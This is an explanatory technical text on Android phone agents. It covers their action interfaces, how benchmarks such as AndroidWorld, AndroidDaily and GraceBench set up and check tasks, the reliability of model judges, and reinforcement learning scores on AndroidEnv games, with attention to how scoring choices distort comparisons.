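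Language models nearly need ready-made gestures. Gemini 3 Flash took 14.7 seconds a step in the AndroidDaily tests. If it had to choose the TOUCH and the LIFT separately, the finger would stay on the icon for about 15 seconds, and every tap would become a long press. A swipe of ten raw actions would take nearly two and a half minutes.

Coordinates are less of a problem for language models than they were for DQN. A language model writes a position as digits, so it can name any pixel while choosing from a small set of symbols. With gesture commands, the agent no longer has to decide how long to press or how to keep a finger moving, but it still has to find the right point on the screen, a skill known as grounding.

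### AndroidWorld's list of actions

AndroidWorld gives its agents a list of this kind. According to Rawles and colleagues, it contains twelve types of action:

- Eight operate the phone: click, long press, scroll, type text, press Enter, go back, go to the home screen, and open an app by name.
- Four manage the attempt: report whether the task is complete or impossible, give an answer to a question, wait, and an action that does nothing and handles internal errors.

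An agent can specify a click by coordinates or, as in M3A, by the number of an element on the screen. AndroidWorld then carries out the action through ADB.

An agent that can open an app by name skips several steps where it could make mistakes. Without that action, it might have to go to the home screen, swipe up and scroll through a drawer of icons, as a person would.

The list has no drag action. Scrolling has a direction (up, down, left or right) but no distance, so an agent can't use it to move an item to a chosen place or a slider to a chosen value. The list also has no zoom, although Rawles and colleagues argue that gestures such as long presses and multi-finger zooming are part of what makes phones more demanding than desktops.

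The MiniWoB++ web tasks have a similar gap. Rawles and colleagues kept 92 of them and left out 11. Four of the 11 were drag tasks. In two, dragging scrolled the page and moved the task out of view, and in the other two, the items didn't respond on Android. They also dropped a slider task because the slider didn't work. These exclusions were sensible, but as a result AndroidWorld contains little evidence about dragging, and researchers have had to measure it with separate tests. The benchmark does include some harder gestures, such as highlighting text, which requires a long press on a word and then moving the ends of the selection.

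### Naming an element instead of a place

An agent that selects named elements doesn't need to aim its taps. Shvo, Hu and colleagues (2021) took this approach with reinforcement learning in *AppBuddy*, published the same year as AndroidEnv. They considered it hopeless for an agent to learn by tapping on any pixel. Their software extracts the elements from the *view hierarchy*, Android's internal tree of everything an app displays, and the agent picks one by number. The software then types into the element if it accepts text, or taps it if it reacts to taps. Choosing a number that doesn't belong to any element has no effect.

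Typing needed another shortcut. One task was to add a Wi-Fi network called Starbucks. An agent choosing at random from 26 letters would type the name correctly about once in 5.4 trillion attempts. Shvo and colleagues therefore gave the agent four pieces of text for each task, one of which was correct.

Choosing from a list of screen elements makes exploration much easier. If every screen has 20 elements and a task takes three taps, a random agent gets all three right about once in 8,000 attempts. On the 6 by 9 grid, its next three gestures would be the right taps about once in 1.26 million attempts, even assuming the grid can reach the buttons. The AppBuddy agents learned tasks of several steps, including some in an alarm clock app, and generalised modestly to other apps. But they had no picture of the screen. They received a written description of each element, such as "Add alarm" for a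 plus sign, so their success doesn't show that they could recognise a plus sign. They also couldn't swipe or long-press.

Xing, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Weakness of Large Language Model Agents*, chose the same route for language models in their benchmark AndroidArena. They had two main objections to AndroidEnv's touches and lifts. Each touch requires another run of the model, and a series of separate touches doesn't reproduce the smooth movement of a real swipe. AndroidArena therefore uses UIAutomator, Android's framework for testing apps, to act directly on the elements. Its actions have four levels:

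| Level | Actions |
|---|---|
| App | Install, launch or stop an app |
| Component | Click, double-click, long-click, enter text, swipe, go back, go to the home screen |
| System | Turn the screen on or off, change the volume or orientation, take a screenshot |
| Task | Declare the task finished |

The agent in the experiments received a shorter list of actions, which didn't mention double-clicks or the volume, for example. Like AndroidWorld's list, AndroidArena's has no drag action, although UIAutomator can perform one.

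The agent works from text alone. The raw description of a screen averaged more than 10,000 tokens (short chunks of text, often a word or part of one), too long for the models of the time to handle comfortably. AndroidArena deletes the parts that only describe layout and merges the rest, which shortened the description of the Clock app from 7,980 tokens to 285. It gives each remaining element an identifier that the agent can use in a command.

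The software also adds explanations. For example, it describes a switch as off and mentions that the agent can turn it on. An agent working from pixels would have to infer this from the colour and position of a small circle. Removing that step helps researchers study planning, as Xing and colleagues did, because a failure is then more likely to be a planning failure. But tests that include these explanations are a poor measure of whether an agent could cope with an app whose elements have no descriptions.

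### Bypassing the screen

The last kind of interface lets an agent call functions instead of touching the screen. AndroidWorld includes functions that send a text message, open a web page or manage contacts, and Rawles and colleagues intend them for research on agents that combine function calls with ordinary taps. Texting Jane to confirm a meeting then takes one call instead of working through a series of screens. The agent still has to work out whom to text and what to say, but it doesn't have to find the Send button.

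Until recently, people had to write such functions by hand. *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions* (Lee, Jin and Lee, 2026) describes DroidTool, a system that uses language models to write Python functions that read or change an app's stored data through ADB. One model proposes the functions, another turns the proposals into specifications, and others write the code, test it and repair what fails.

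A function that deletes a note can't be tested properly unless there is a note to delete, so DroidTool tests related functions in sequence on a real emulator. One creates a note, another reads it, and a third deletes it. Of 121 proposed functions, 113 passed this way, compared with 82 when each was tested separately.

Lee and colleagues compared several interfaces on 335 tasks from three benchmarks, using Gemini 3.5 Flash as the model each time and averaging the results over three runs.

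| What the agent could use | Tasks completed | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 74.7% | 8.1 |
| Screen and command line | 77.0% | 7.8 |
| Screen and DroidTool functions | 79.2% | 6.5 |

With special functions, the agent completed about 15 more tasks than with the screen alone. The reduction in steps is clearer, at about a fifth, and the functions saved more than ten steps on complex tasks such as setting an alarm. They outperformed the command line by only about two percentage points, and results varied by similar amounts between runs, so it is uncertain whether they help much more than letting the agent type commands.

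The saving comes from skipping the work that a phone benchmark was meant to test. An agent that writes straight into a notes app's database doesn't have to open the note, select the old text or find the keyboard, and a confusing menu doesn't affect it. The functions also depend on human experts, because DroidTool works from documents they wrote describing where each app keeps its data. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they have done little to check the functions' effects on the screen.

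This method also needs an app whose data the agent can reach. The apps in AndroidWorld keep their data on the phone and don't require a login, which makes them both reproducible and good candidates for direct access. Lee and colleagues left the Instagram and Walmart tasks out of another of the benchmarks because those apps depend on remote servers, which would make the tests less stable. Food delivery apps, where a real assistant would be useful, also depend on remote servers.

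Hu and colleagues make a general case for having agents use the screen. Commands and functions give clear feedback, such as a success or failure code, and cost less to run, but they work only where a developer has provided them. The survey cites an estimate that 60 to 80 per cent of business workflows are available only through a graphical interface. The screen can also show information that a function may leave out, such as a warning in red or a greyed-out button.

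Scores from agents with different interfaces are therefore hard to compare, even on the same benchmark. On AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, the DroidTool agent completed 77.3% and its screen-only counterpart 69.8%. Both used the same model, so the 7.5-point difference came from the interface, apart from any effect of chance. A table that ranks models without reporting the actions available to each agent may make such a difference look like a difference between models.

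## How a task is set up and its success checked

Unlike an Atari game, Android has no built-in score. For a task such as setting an alarm for seven o'clock, researchers have to define the goal, the starting state, the end of the episode and the reward. A mistake in any of these can change an agent's score, whichever interface the agent uses.

### A task in AndroidEnv

AndroidEnv stores each task as a structured message that a program can read. Toyama and colleagues list what the message specifies. For the alarm task, they describe only the app launch, reward and ending, so the other entries in the last column are illustrative.

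| Part | What it specifies | Alarm task |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | Preparation of the phone, such as installing apps | Nothing, because Clock comes with Android |
| Reset | What happens at the start of each episode, such as launching an app, clearing its cache or pinning the screen to it | Delete old alarms and open Clock |
| End of episode | A message from the phone or app, or a time limit | The agent sets an alarm, or two minutes pass |
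| Reward | The signal that earns a reward | 1 when the agent sets an alarm |

Each entry affects how hard the task is. If the researcher forgets to delete old alarms, some episodes begin with an alarm already in place. Pinning the screen to Clock keeps the agent out of other apps, so its random touches hit useful buttons more often. At five actions a second, a two-minute limit allows 600 actions.

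The reward entry also determines which mistakes are not penalized. Toyama and colleagues describe the alarm task as rewarding any alarm, so an agent that sets one for 3:12 a.m. gets the same reward as one that sets it for 7:00 a.m. That is acceptable for a reinforcement learning agent, which receives no instructions in words, but not for an assistant.

The roughly 100 tasks that came with AndroidEnv include the games Catch, pinball and solitaire, the number puzzle 2048, chess in the DroidFish app, and setting a timer in Clock. Several tasks share an app and differ only in the game level, the difficulty or the reward signal, so the set tests fewer distinct skills than it has tasks. Toyama and colleagues present it as a starting point for researchers to extend, not as a definitive benchmark.

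### Rewards from log messages

Android apps can write log messages, short lines of text that programmers normally use to find bugs. AndroidEnv can watch for a particular message through ADB and turn it into a reward. It can also use signals from Android's accessibility service.

A game can log each new point as it happens, which gives a dense reward. But most apps don't log the event a researcher wants to reward. According to Rawles and colleagues, using logs for rewards requires researchers to modify an app's source code and add logging for each task. They consider this approach well suited to games, where success is easy to verify. It doesn't work for apps whose source code is unavailable.

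The reliability of a log message also depends on where in the code the programmer put it. Suppose the Clock app logs "alarm set" when the user presses Save, just before it stores the alarm. If storing fails, the agent still gets its reward, although the alarm will not ring.

### How AndroidWorld builds its tasks

AndroidWorld checks success without modifying the apps, by reading results from wherever the apps store them. A notes app saves a note as a file, an expenses app adds a row to a database, and switching on Wi-Fi changes a system setting. The benchmark can access all three through ADB. The same code can check for a file in a notes app, a drawing app or a file manager, so researchers write fewer checks.

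The benchmark has 116 task templates in 20 apps. A template is an instruction with blanks, such as "Create a new contact for {name}. Their number is {number}." A random seed, a number that determines the computer's random choices, sets the values in the blanks and the matching starting state. A template always produces the same task from the same seed, so a task can be repeated exactly or varied by changing the seed. A later section on generality covers how much this variation changes an agent's score.

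Everything else stays as constant as possible. The phone is always an emulated Pixel 6 running Android 13, and its clock resets to 15:34 UTC on 15 October 2023 before each task, so "this Friday" always means the same date. The apps need no login and keep their data on the phone. They are either part of Android or fixed versions from F-Droid, a collection of open-source apps.

These requirements narrow the choice of apps. Just over half of the templates come from four apps: a calendar, Android's Settings, the notes app Markor and a recipe app. Rawles and colleagues argue that open-source apps can be harder for agents than popular ones, which tend to have more polished screens and more shortcuts.

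### One task from setup to teardown

Rawles and colleagues publish simplified code for a task in which the agent sends a text message. An attempt goes like this:

1. *Parameters.* The seed produces a phone number and a message. The agent receives an instruction to send that message to that number with Simple SMS Messenger.
2. *Setup.* AndroidWorld resets the clock and empties the phone's database of text messages. Without this, a message from an earlier attempt could earn a reward.
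3. *Attempt.* The agent operates the phone until it reports that it has finished or has taken 12 steps.
4. *Check.* The software reads the message database and searches for a message with the right number and text. If there is one, the agent gets a reward of 1, and otherwise 0.
5. *Teardown.* AndroidWorld empties the database again, so that the next task starts clean.

This check only requires the right message to be in the database at the end, so the agent can open the contact list, paste the number or correct a typing error along the way. It can also pass an agent that doesn't follow the instruction. An agent that used a different messaging app would pass, because the database belongs to the phone and not to the app. An agent that first sent the message to a stranger by mistake would also pass, because the published code only searches for the correct message.

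When a task requires the agent to delete or edit something, the setup includes decoys. Before the agent deletes Friday's appointments, for example, the setup also adds appointments on other days, so the agent has to choose which ones to remove.

About a fifth of the templates are questions, such as which events are in the calendar on a certain date. These tasks don't require changing anything on the phone, so AndroidWorld compares the agent's answer with the expected one. The setup keeps random events off that date, because an extra event would make the expected answer wrong. The instruction specifies a format, such as titles only, separated by commas, so an agent that finds the right events but answers in a full sentence could be marked wrong.

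A few results aren't stored anywhere convenient. For example, one task asks the agent to set a timer to a given length without starting it, and AndroidWorld checks the time shown on the screen.

### Half credit

Some tasks combine two others. In one, the agent creates a note in Markor and then shares its content by text message. The reward is the average of two checks:

$$r=\frac{\text{note exists with the right text}+\text{message exists with the right text}}{2}$$

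Each check gives 1 or 0. An agent that saves the note but doesn't send it scores 0.5. An agent that makes a typing error in the note and then shares it with the error fails both checks and scores 0, although it carried out both parts of the instruction. Another task gives half credit for turning on Wi-Fi and half for opening an app.

Partial credit helps researchers who train agents because it rewards progress, but it makes the average harder to interpret. An agent that averages 50% on ten such tasks may have finished five and failed five, or it may have done half of each and finished none. Only the first agent would be of much use to someone who wanted the tasks done.

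### When the check itself is wrong

Writing a check that works for every random variant of a task is hard. Six volunteers with programming experience tried AndroidWorld's tasks during development, which led to fixes for more than 30 bugs.

AndroidWorld's checks apparently still had some problems. *ScopeAct* (Zhang, 2026), a paper on a faster kind of phone agent, scored agents with both the original checks and a corrected version. Under the official rules, the best two agents were 1.7 percentage points apart, or about six of the 348 attempts each agent made, so a few wrong verdicts could change the ranking.

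Checks on other benchmarks also go wrong. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that 15.3% of the failures reviewers examined on five web and desktop benchmarks were not the agent's fault. OSWorld, the benchmark closest to AndroidWorld in method, also inspects the state of the machine. In 8 of its 57 audited failures, the agent had succeeded, typically by a solution that the check didn't allow for. But reviewers found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures on WorkArena, a benchmark of office software that also uses such checks, so the method can work well when the checks are careful. These figures cover only failures, so they don't show how often an agent passed when it shouldn't have.

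Careful checks take a lot of work. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) presents AnyAppBench, which gives agents the same goal in several competing apps and has a programmed check for each of its 520 task-app pairs. A language model diagnoses failed attempts but does not decide whether an attempt passed.

### Comparing actions with a recorded person

A cheaper approach needs no check on the phone at all. Researchers record people carrying out tasks, show an agent each recorded screen in turn, and compare the agent's next action with what the person did. Rawles, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Android in the Wild*, collected 715,142 such recordings. Two actions match under these rules:

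- Two taps match if they are within 14% of the screen of each other, or if they fall on the same element, after the software enlarges its outline to 240%.
- Two scrolls match if both are mainly vertical or both mainly horizontal.
- Any other actions must at least be of the same type.

The *partial* score is the share of steps that match. The *complete* score counts only recordings in which every step matches.

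These rules are lenient. On a screen 1080 pixels wide, 14% of the width is 151 pixels, while the smallest button Google recommends is about 126 pixels wide. A tap can therefore miss its button and still count as correct. The scroll rule ignores direction, so scrolling up matches scrolling down.

However, the comparison penalizes an agent for reaching the same result by a different route. Suppose a person takes five steps to set an alarm for six on Saturday: open Clock, tap the plus sign, set the time, choose Saturday, save. At the third step, the agent proposes choosing Saturday first, which counts as a mismatch. At the fourth step, the agent receives the person's screen, where the time is already set, and correctly chooses Saturday. Its partial score is 0.8 and its complete score is 0, although it would have set the right alarm on a live phone. *Android in the Wild* gives a simpler example: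 the phone's back button and an app's own back button often do the same thing, but they count as different actions because they are in different places.

The agent also never has to recover from its own mistakes, because after a wrong tap it still sees the next screen from the person's recording. An agent that would get lost on a live phone can therefore keep matching the recorded actions, and one that is good at noticing and undoing errors gets no credit for it.

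When people judged a sample of the *Android in the Wild* results, their scores were usually higher than the complete match scores. The complete match score works as a lower bound, and the partial match score correlated with human judgement, especially on short tasks.

Li, Bishop and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents*, used this kind of scoring on AndroidControl, a set of 15,283 recordings from 833 apps. Their rules accept some equivalent actions, but they acknowledge that the method doesn't reward alternative routes or corrections. They also point out how quickly errors add up. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing n steps is

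$$P(\text{complete})=p^n$$

Their best model got 71.5% of steps right when it received only the overall goal. At that rate, it would get all five steps of a five-step task right about 19% of the time. To finish 95% of such tasks, an agent would need about 99% accuracy on each step. This calculation assumes that the agent can't recover from mistakes and that only the recorded route counts, so an agent might do better than 19% on a live phone. One paper could report 71.5% of steps correct and another 19% of tasks completed for the same agent.

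Recordings have the great advantage of covering a wider range of apps. The 833 apps in AndroidControl include Amazon, Booking.com and Spotify, none of which would meet AndroidWorld's requirements.

### A model as the judge

A commercial shopping app keeps its orders on the company's servers, where ADB can't reach them. AndroidDaily has 350 tasks in 94 commercial apps, with instructions ranging from precise ones, such as ordering a luxury car between two places, to vague ones, such as "play something funny". Its tasks can't be checked by querying a database, and often they have no single right answer.

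Sui and colleagues built GRADE, a judge based on a model that can interpret images. Each task has a written guideline that lists what the agent must do, how good its output must be, and what it must not do, such as completing a payment that the user only wanted to preview. GRADE goes through the screenshots in order and records relevant facts, such as a price that disappears on the next screen. It then compares these facts with the guideline to decide whether the attempt succeeded.

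To test the judge, Sui and colleagues had people review 879 attempts in three rounds. GRADE agreed with them on 87.37%:

| | People: success | People: failure |
|---|---|---|
| GRADE: success | 188 | 86 |
| GRADE: failure | 25 | 580 |

Most attempts failed, so a judge that failed every attempt would have agreed with people 75.8% of the time, which makes GRADE's agreement with people less impressive. GRADE also passed more attempts than people did (274 versus 213), and almost a third of its passes were wrong.

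Most false passes occurred because the judge missed a small error, such as a wrong item in the basket or a condition the agent had ignored. There were 86 false passes with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge and 279 with the older GPT-4o. Gemini 3 Pro was also one of the agents tested, and it is unclear whether a judge favours agents built on related models.

People also find it hard to judge whether an attempt succeeded. Sui and colleagues asked five non-experts to judge 100 visually ambiguous attempts. With the guidelines, the non-experts agreed with the expert verdict on 56% to 67% of the attempts, while GRADE agreed with it on 73%. GRADE is thus a reasonable substitute for a hurried human reviewer, but not for a careful one.

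The best agent, built on Gemini 3 Flash, completed 62.0% of the tasks according to GRADE. Gemini 3 Pro followed with 58.6%. The best model trained specifically to operate screens reached 42.3%, and the weakest 9.7%. Tasks with three or more conditions were harder for every agent, and tasks that involved several apps were harder still for most. Gemini 3 Pro completed 63.0% of tasks with at most one app and 41.9% of the rest.

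The judge's errors distort these scores unevenly. In the reviewed sample, GRADE marked 11.7% of real successes as failures and 12.9% of real failures as successes. If those rates applied to every agent, a score of 62.0% would mean a true success rate of about 65%, and a score of 29.7% would mean about 22%, so the gap between strong and weak agents would be wider than it appears. But the rates can't be the same for all agents, because an agent that failed every task would then score 12.9%, and the weakest agent scored 9.7%.

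Reviewing the screenshots step by step also shows why agents fail. One agent had to choose a pizza from a menu that had none, and tapped scrambled eggs with tomatoes. When Sui and colleagues showed the same model the same picture and asked about the pizza, it answered that there wasn't one. A pass-or-fail check would have recorded the failure without revealing that the model could recognise the dishes.

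Results from live apps also go out of date quickly. Companies redesign their screens, test different versions on different users and personalise what each account shows. Sui and colleagues ran each task once per agent and describe the success rates as a snapshot.

### Checking the steps in between

Two attempts that end in the same state can take very different paths. One agent goes straight to the goal, while another opens the wrong page, goes back and repeats the mistake first. Some benchmarks check milestones, such as whether the agent reached the search results, but both agents pass these checks too.

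In October, *How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduced GraceBench, which scores every step. It has 169 tasks in 10 commercial apps on physical phones. For each app, an AI agent explored the screens and drew a map of them and the actions that lead from one to another. People then reviewed the maps, which contain 2,909 screens in total. Each task uses the part of the map that leads to its goal, including alternative routes.

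While an agent works, the phone records video. A model then matches each step to the map and gives it one of four labels:

- *On path*: the action followed a valid connection towards the goal.
- *Stagnation*: the action changed nothing that matters.
- *Deviation*: the agent left the part of the map that belongs to the task.
- *Recovery*: the agent returned to it.

The benchmark also detects loops, in which an agent keeps repeating actions without getting anywhere.

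Eleven models attempted every task twice, once with a short instruction and once with detailed directions. Of the 3,718 attempts, 1,294 succeeded, and 51.24% of the successful attempts included a deviation or a loop. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate, 63.9% with either kind of instruction, but the lowest score for recovering from deviations. That score covers only cases where a model deviated. A model that rarely deviates may do so mainly in difficult places, so the score doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol is worse at recovering in general.

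How much an unnecessary step matters depends on the task. Opening a menu unnecessarily wastes a few seconds, but the back button doesn't undo an unnecessary tap on "Follow" or "Send". AndroidWorld's text-message check would miss that kind of mistake.

Step-by-step scoring can also count a good decision as a mistake. The maps don't cover everything in an app, so an agent that finds a legitimate shortcut outside them may receive a deviation label. The labels themselves come from a model, and the team tested them against human experts on 3,487 steps. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

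$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.80 for deviations, 0.77 for recoveries and 0.87 for loops. The counts for GRADE give a kappa of about 0.69, although GRADE evaluates whole attempts rather than single steps.

Small labelling errors matter more when a statistic depends on every step of an attempt. If the model wrongly flagged 2% of steps, about 13% of flawless seven-step attempts would have at least one false flag. The true share of successes with a detour could therefore be somewhat lower than 51.24%, though errors at that rate would fall far short of explaining the whole figure.

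## What reinforcement learning agents scored on Android games

DeepMind researchers published the first AndroidEnv scores with the platform in 2021. Every agent they tested learned from scratch by trial and error, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but they still show how much a phone game's difficulty depends on its controls. A year later, largely the same team built an agent that learned the controls first, and its results help explain the earlier failures.

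### Six agents, six tasks

Toyama and colleagues picked six tasks to represent the range of apps and controls on Android:

- *Catch*: move under a falling ball.
- *Press Button*: press a button on the screen.
- *Rocket Sleigh*: steer a flying sleigh.
- *Apple Flinger*: pull back a slingshot and let go.
- *2048*: slide numbered tiles together so that equal ones merge.
- *Blockinger*: arrange falling pieces into full rows, as in Tetris.

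Three of the six algorithms, DDPG, D4PG and MPO, output continuous numbers. D4PG is a version of DDPG that predicts a range of possible future rewards instead of a single average, and MPO gradually shifts its policy towards the actions it estimates to be best. The other three, DQN, R2D2 and IMPALA, chose from the 108 actions of the 6 by 9 grid. R2D2 is a version of DQN with a memory added, and IMPALA adjusts its policy directly from the experience of many copies of the agent.

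The shrunken screen images were about as large as those in Atari research, so the team could reuse the neural network designs that the algorithms' inventors published. They averaged four runs of each configuration and rescaled the scores so that 1.0 was average human performance.

Almost every agent solved Catch, and none did anything useful on Blockinger. The discrete agents did better overall than the continuous agents, which did well only on games that needed no complex gestures. Toyama and colleagues published these scores only as a chart, so the broad pattern is more informative than the size of any particular gap.

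### Why Blockinger was so hard

Toyama and colleagues blame a combination of three things for the failure on Blockinger: highly structured controls, time pressure and sparse rewards. Catch, by contrast, has simple controls and dense rewards. Four of the games compare as follows:

| Game | Controls | Does the game wait for the player? | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch | Touch a place on the screen | No | Frequent |
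| 2048 | Swipe in one of four directions | Yes | Frequent |
| Apple Flinger | Drag a slingshot and let go | Yes | Rare |
| Blockinger | Tap particular buttons | No | Rare |

Almost all of the agents learned to catch the ball in Catch even though it keeps falling, so time pressure alone doesn't make them fail. Comparing the games can't isolate the other causes of failure, because any two games differ in their controls and in at least one other respect.

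The causes also make each other worse, because awkward controls and time pressure make an already rare reward even rarer. According to the notes accompanying *Blockinger*'s code, a player earns 100 points for clearing one row, 300 for two at once, 500 for three and 800 for four. On the usual Tetris board a row has ten squares and a piece fills four, so the player has to fit at least three pieces together before scoring. An agent that taps at random hits a given cell with about one gesture in 108, and each piece keeps falling in the meantime.

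An agent that has received only rewards of zero can't learn which button is better, and more training doesn't help unless it happens to clear a row.

### Why the discrete agents did better

The two groups of agents in the 2021 results differed in several ways, so the results alone don't show that a phone agent should choose from a list of actions.

One difference was where the algorithms had previously succeeded. DQN, R2D2 and IMPALA were best known for their results on Atari games, and DeepMind's researchers were giving them Atari-sized images of simple games. DDPG and related algorithms had mostly succeeded at controlling simulated robots, where the right action is naturally a set of continuous numbers.

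The agents also differed in the form of their actions. A discrete agent could return to exactly the same cell, while a continuous agent had to choose between touching and lifting by outputting a number, which AndroidEnv rounded.

The third difference was in the agents' input. The team describes adding the location of the last action for the discrete agents and mentions nothing similar for the continuous ones. If the continuous agents did not receive it, that would have mattered little in Catch but a great deal in a game that requires dragging.

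Separating these explanations would have taken more runs. Researchers could give a continuous agent the location of its last touch, or snap its touches to the centres of the grid cells, and change nothing else. They could also remove the location input from R2D2, which has a memory and may not need it. Without such runs, the results show only that the discrete agents, as configured, did better than the continuous ones on these games.

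### An agent that learns gestures first

Comanici and colleagues treated gestures as a skill that an agent could learn once and then use in every app. Their agent has three levels, and each of the top two sends commands to the level below it.

| Level | What it receives | What it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The game's reward | Tap, swipe or fling |
| Middle | The screen image, the game's reward and the type of gesture | The target: one of 54 places for a tap, one of 54 × 54 start and end points for a swipe, or one of 8 directions for a fling |
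| Lowest | The gesture, its target and the last touch position | One of the 108 grid actions |

In Apple Flinger, for example, the top level might choose a swipe. The middle level uses the screen image to choose the cell with the slingshot as the start and a cell to its left as the end. The lowest level then lifts, touches the first cell, touches the second and lifts again. After that, the middle level receives a new image and chooses again.

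The lowest level gets no screen image as input, so it can work in any app. A swipe from cell 20 to cell 19 needs the same touches in a slingshot game as in a settings menu.

### How the lowest level learns

The lowest level doesn't learn from the game's score. It gets a reward of its own whenever it completes the gesture that the level above asked for. Write p_t for the cell that the finger touches at step t, and 0 if the finger is up. For a swipe from cell A to cell B, the reward is

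$$C_{A,B}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the latest positions are } 0,\,A,\,\ldots,\,B,\,0 \text{ with the finger down in between}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The sequence "up, A, D, B, up" earns a 1, because the finger may pass through other cells on the way. The sequence "up, A, up, B, up" earns nothing, because the finger left the screen between A and B and made two taps.

A second quantity determines when the lowest level is done:

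$$\gamma_{A,B}=1-C_{A,B}$$

The discount from the usual formula for total reward is 1 here until the swipe is complete, then drops to 0, which ends the subtask. Late rewards before that point count in full, so a swipe that wanders across twenty cells earns as much as a direct one. This works for a slingshot that responds only to where the finger lets go, but less well for an app that responds to the path.

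Rewards of this kind are also sparse. An agent acting at random makes a required swipe from A to B only about once in 5,832 gestures, even if any route is allowed. Comanici and colleagues addressed this with *hindsight relabelling*. If the agent was supposed to swipe from A to B but ended at C, the training software also stores the attempt as a successful swipe from A to C.

By a rough calculation, ten million random actions contain about 2.5 million gestures, since a random gesture takes about four raw actions. Only about 430 of those gestures would match the swipe the agent was supposed to make at the time. But about half of all random gestures are swipes of some kind, so relabelling turns about 1.25 million of them into successful examples. The real agent didn't stay random for long, so its numbers will have been different, but relabelling would have helped it in the same way.

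The lowest level has one neural network for each type of gesture, and training these networks took about ten million steps in total. The team trained them only once, because every agent that later learned a game used the same networks.

### How the upper levels divide the work

The middle level has 2,916 possible swipes, a large number for DQN. The team therefore had the network score the 54 start points and the 54 end points separately, so it estimates only 108 values. If every successful shot in Apple Flinger starts at the slingshot, the agent learns about that starting cell from each success, whatever the end point was. But separate scores can't represent cases where the best end point depends on the start, such as when cell 12 is a good place to let go only if the drag began in cell 20.

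Choosing the gesture type first also keeps swipes from crowding out taps and flings. An agent that picks uniformly at random from all 2,978 gestures has a 1 in 2,978 chance of making a given tap. If it first picks one of the three types at random and then a target, the chance is 1 in 162 for a given tap, 1 in 24 for a given fling and 1 in 8,748 for a given swipe.

The top level keeps a table of three numbers, one for each type of gesture, and learns which type brings the most reward per step over the whole episode. Because it doesn't receive the screen image, it can learn that 2048 is played with flings, but not that a particular menu needs a tap before the next swipe. This design suits the games in the experiment, which mostly need only one kind of gesture, but ordinary apps mix gestures all the time.

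### What the gestures were worth

Comanici and colleagues compared their agent with random play, a plain DQN agent and people. The last column below rescales the hierarchical agent's score so that random play is 0 and human play is 1:

$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{\text{agent}-\text{random}}{\text{human}-\text{random}}$$

| Game | Random | DQN | Hierarchical agent | Human | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
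| Apple Flinger | 150 | 0 | 1,899 ± 276 | 3,000 | 0.61 |
| Blockinger | 0 | 0 | 44,414 ± 2,369 | none given | – |
| Catch | −0.5 | −0.72 | 0.96 ± 0.15 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 2048 | 1,000 | 1,126 | 1,615 ± 161 | 6,000 | 0.12 |
| Dodge | 0 | 0 | 0.3 ± 0.09 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Flood-It (easy) | 2 | 0 | 8.4 ± 0.28 | 7 | 1.28 |
| Nostalgic Racer | 310 | 196 | 372 ± 41 | 1,000 | 0.09 |
| Vector Pinball | 9,000 | 7,478 | 33,240 ± 8,028 | 13,000 | 6.06 |

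Plain DQN did worse than random play on five of the eight games and no better on two. It beat random play only on 2048, by 126 points, with a spread of 105. A trained agent can do worse than a random one if it settles on a few useless actions. In Apple Flinger, every DQN run finished with 0 while random play scored 150, probably because random touches fire the slingshot now and then.

Almost every agent solved Catch in 2021, but here DQN scored below random play, which is puzzling. Either DQN was the exception in 2021 or something in the set-up has changed since. The same algorithm can evidently give very different results on what looks like the same task, so a single baseline score deserves some caution.

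The hierarchical agent beat both DQN and random play on all eight games, and the size of the improvement suggests what made some of them difficult. Ready-made gestures raised the Apple Flinger score from 0 to 1,899, so the controls were a large part of the difficulty there. In 2048, any fling in the right direction moves the tiles, and the agent could fling from the start, but it got only 12% of the way from random to human play. The remaining difficulty is strategy, which better gestures would not remove. Similarly, any tap affects the score in the racing game, but the agent finished only 62 points above random play.

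This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the controls either. Ready-made gestures also reduce the number of decisions between rewards, because each gesture replaces four or more raw actions, and this makes sparse rewards easier to learn from. The hierarchical agent also had ten million steps of gesture practice in addition to its training in each game.

Scores rose the most on Blockinger, from 0 to 44,414 points. If the reward equals the game's own score, the agent cleared between 222 and 444 rows, not counting any bonuses. But the task was a variant called "blockinger_squares". The name suggests that only square pieces fall, which would make the game much easier because the player would never have to rotate a piece or fit it into an awkward gap. The result therefore doesn't show that the 2022 agent solved the task that all six agents failed in 2021.

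Comanici and colleagues report only tasks on which at least one of their agents improved during training. An average over the table would therefore also overstate how well the agent does on AndroidEnv's tasks in general.

### How one pinball game changes the average

Researchers usually boil a table like this down to one number. Seven of the eight games have a human score, and the mean of their normalised scores is

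$$\frac{0.61+0.97+0.12+0.30+1.28+0.09+6.06}{7}\approx 1.35$$

The agent beat people on only two of the seven games, Flood-It and pinball, so this figure doesn't mean that it generally plays 35% better than they do. It did worse than people on the other five games, and on two of those it was barely better than random.

Pinball accounts for almost two thirds of the total. The agent played it well, but its normalised score of 6.06 is also high because the formula divides by the gap between human and random play, which was only 4,000 points (13,000 against 9,000). If people had averaged 11,000, the agent's normalised pinball score would have doubled to 12.12 and the mean would have risen to 2.21. Comanici and colleagues don't report who the human players were or how long they practised, although their skill affects the result as much as the agent's does.

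Other ways of summarising the same seven games give quite different answers:

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 1.35 |
| Mean without subtracting random play | 0.90 |
| Mean with each game capped at 1 | 0.59 |
| Mean without pinball | 0.56 |
| Median | 0.61 |
| Geometric mean | 0.55 |
| Games on which the agent beat people | 2 of 7 |

The median is the middle score, here 0.61 on Apple Flinger. It doesn't depend on how far the pinball score is above it, but it also doesn't reflect how badly the agent did on its weakest games. If the agent had scored zero on the racing game, 2048 and Dodge, the median would still be 0.61.

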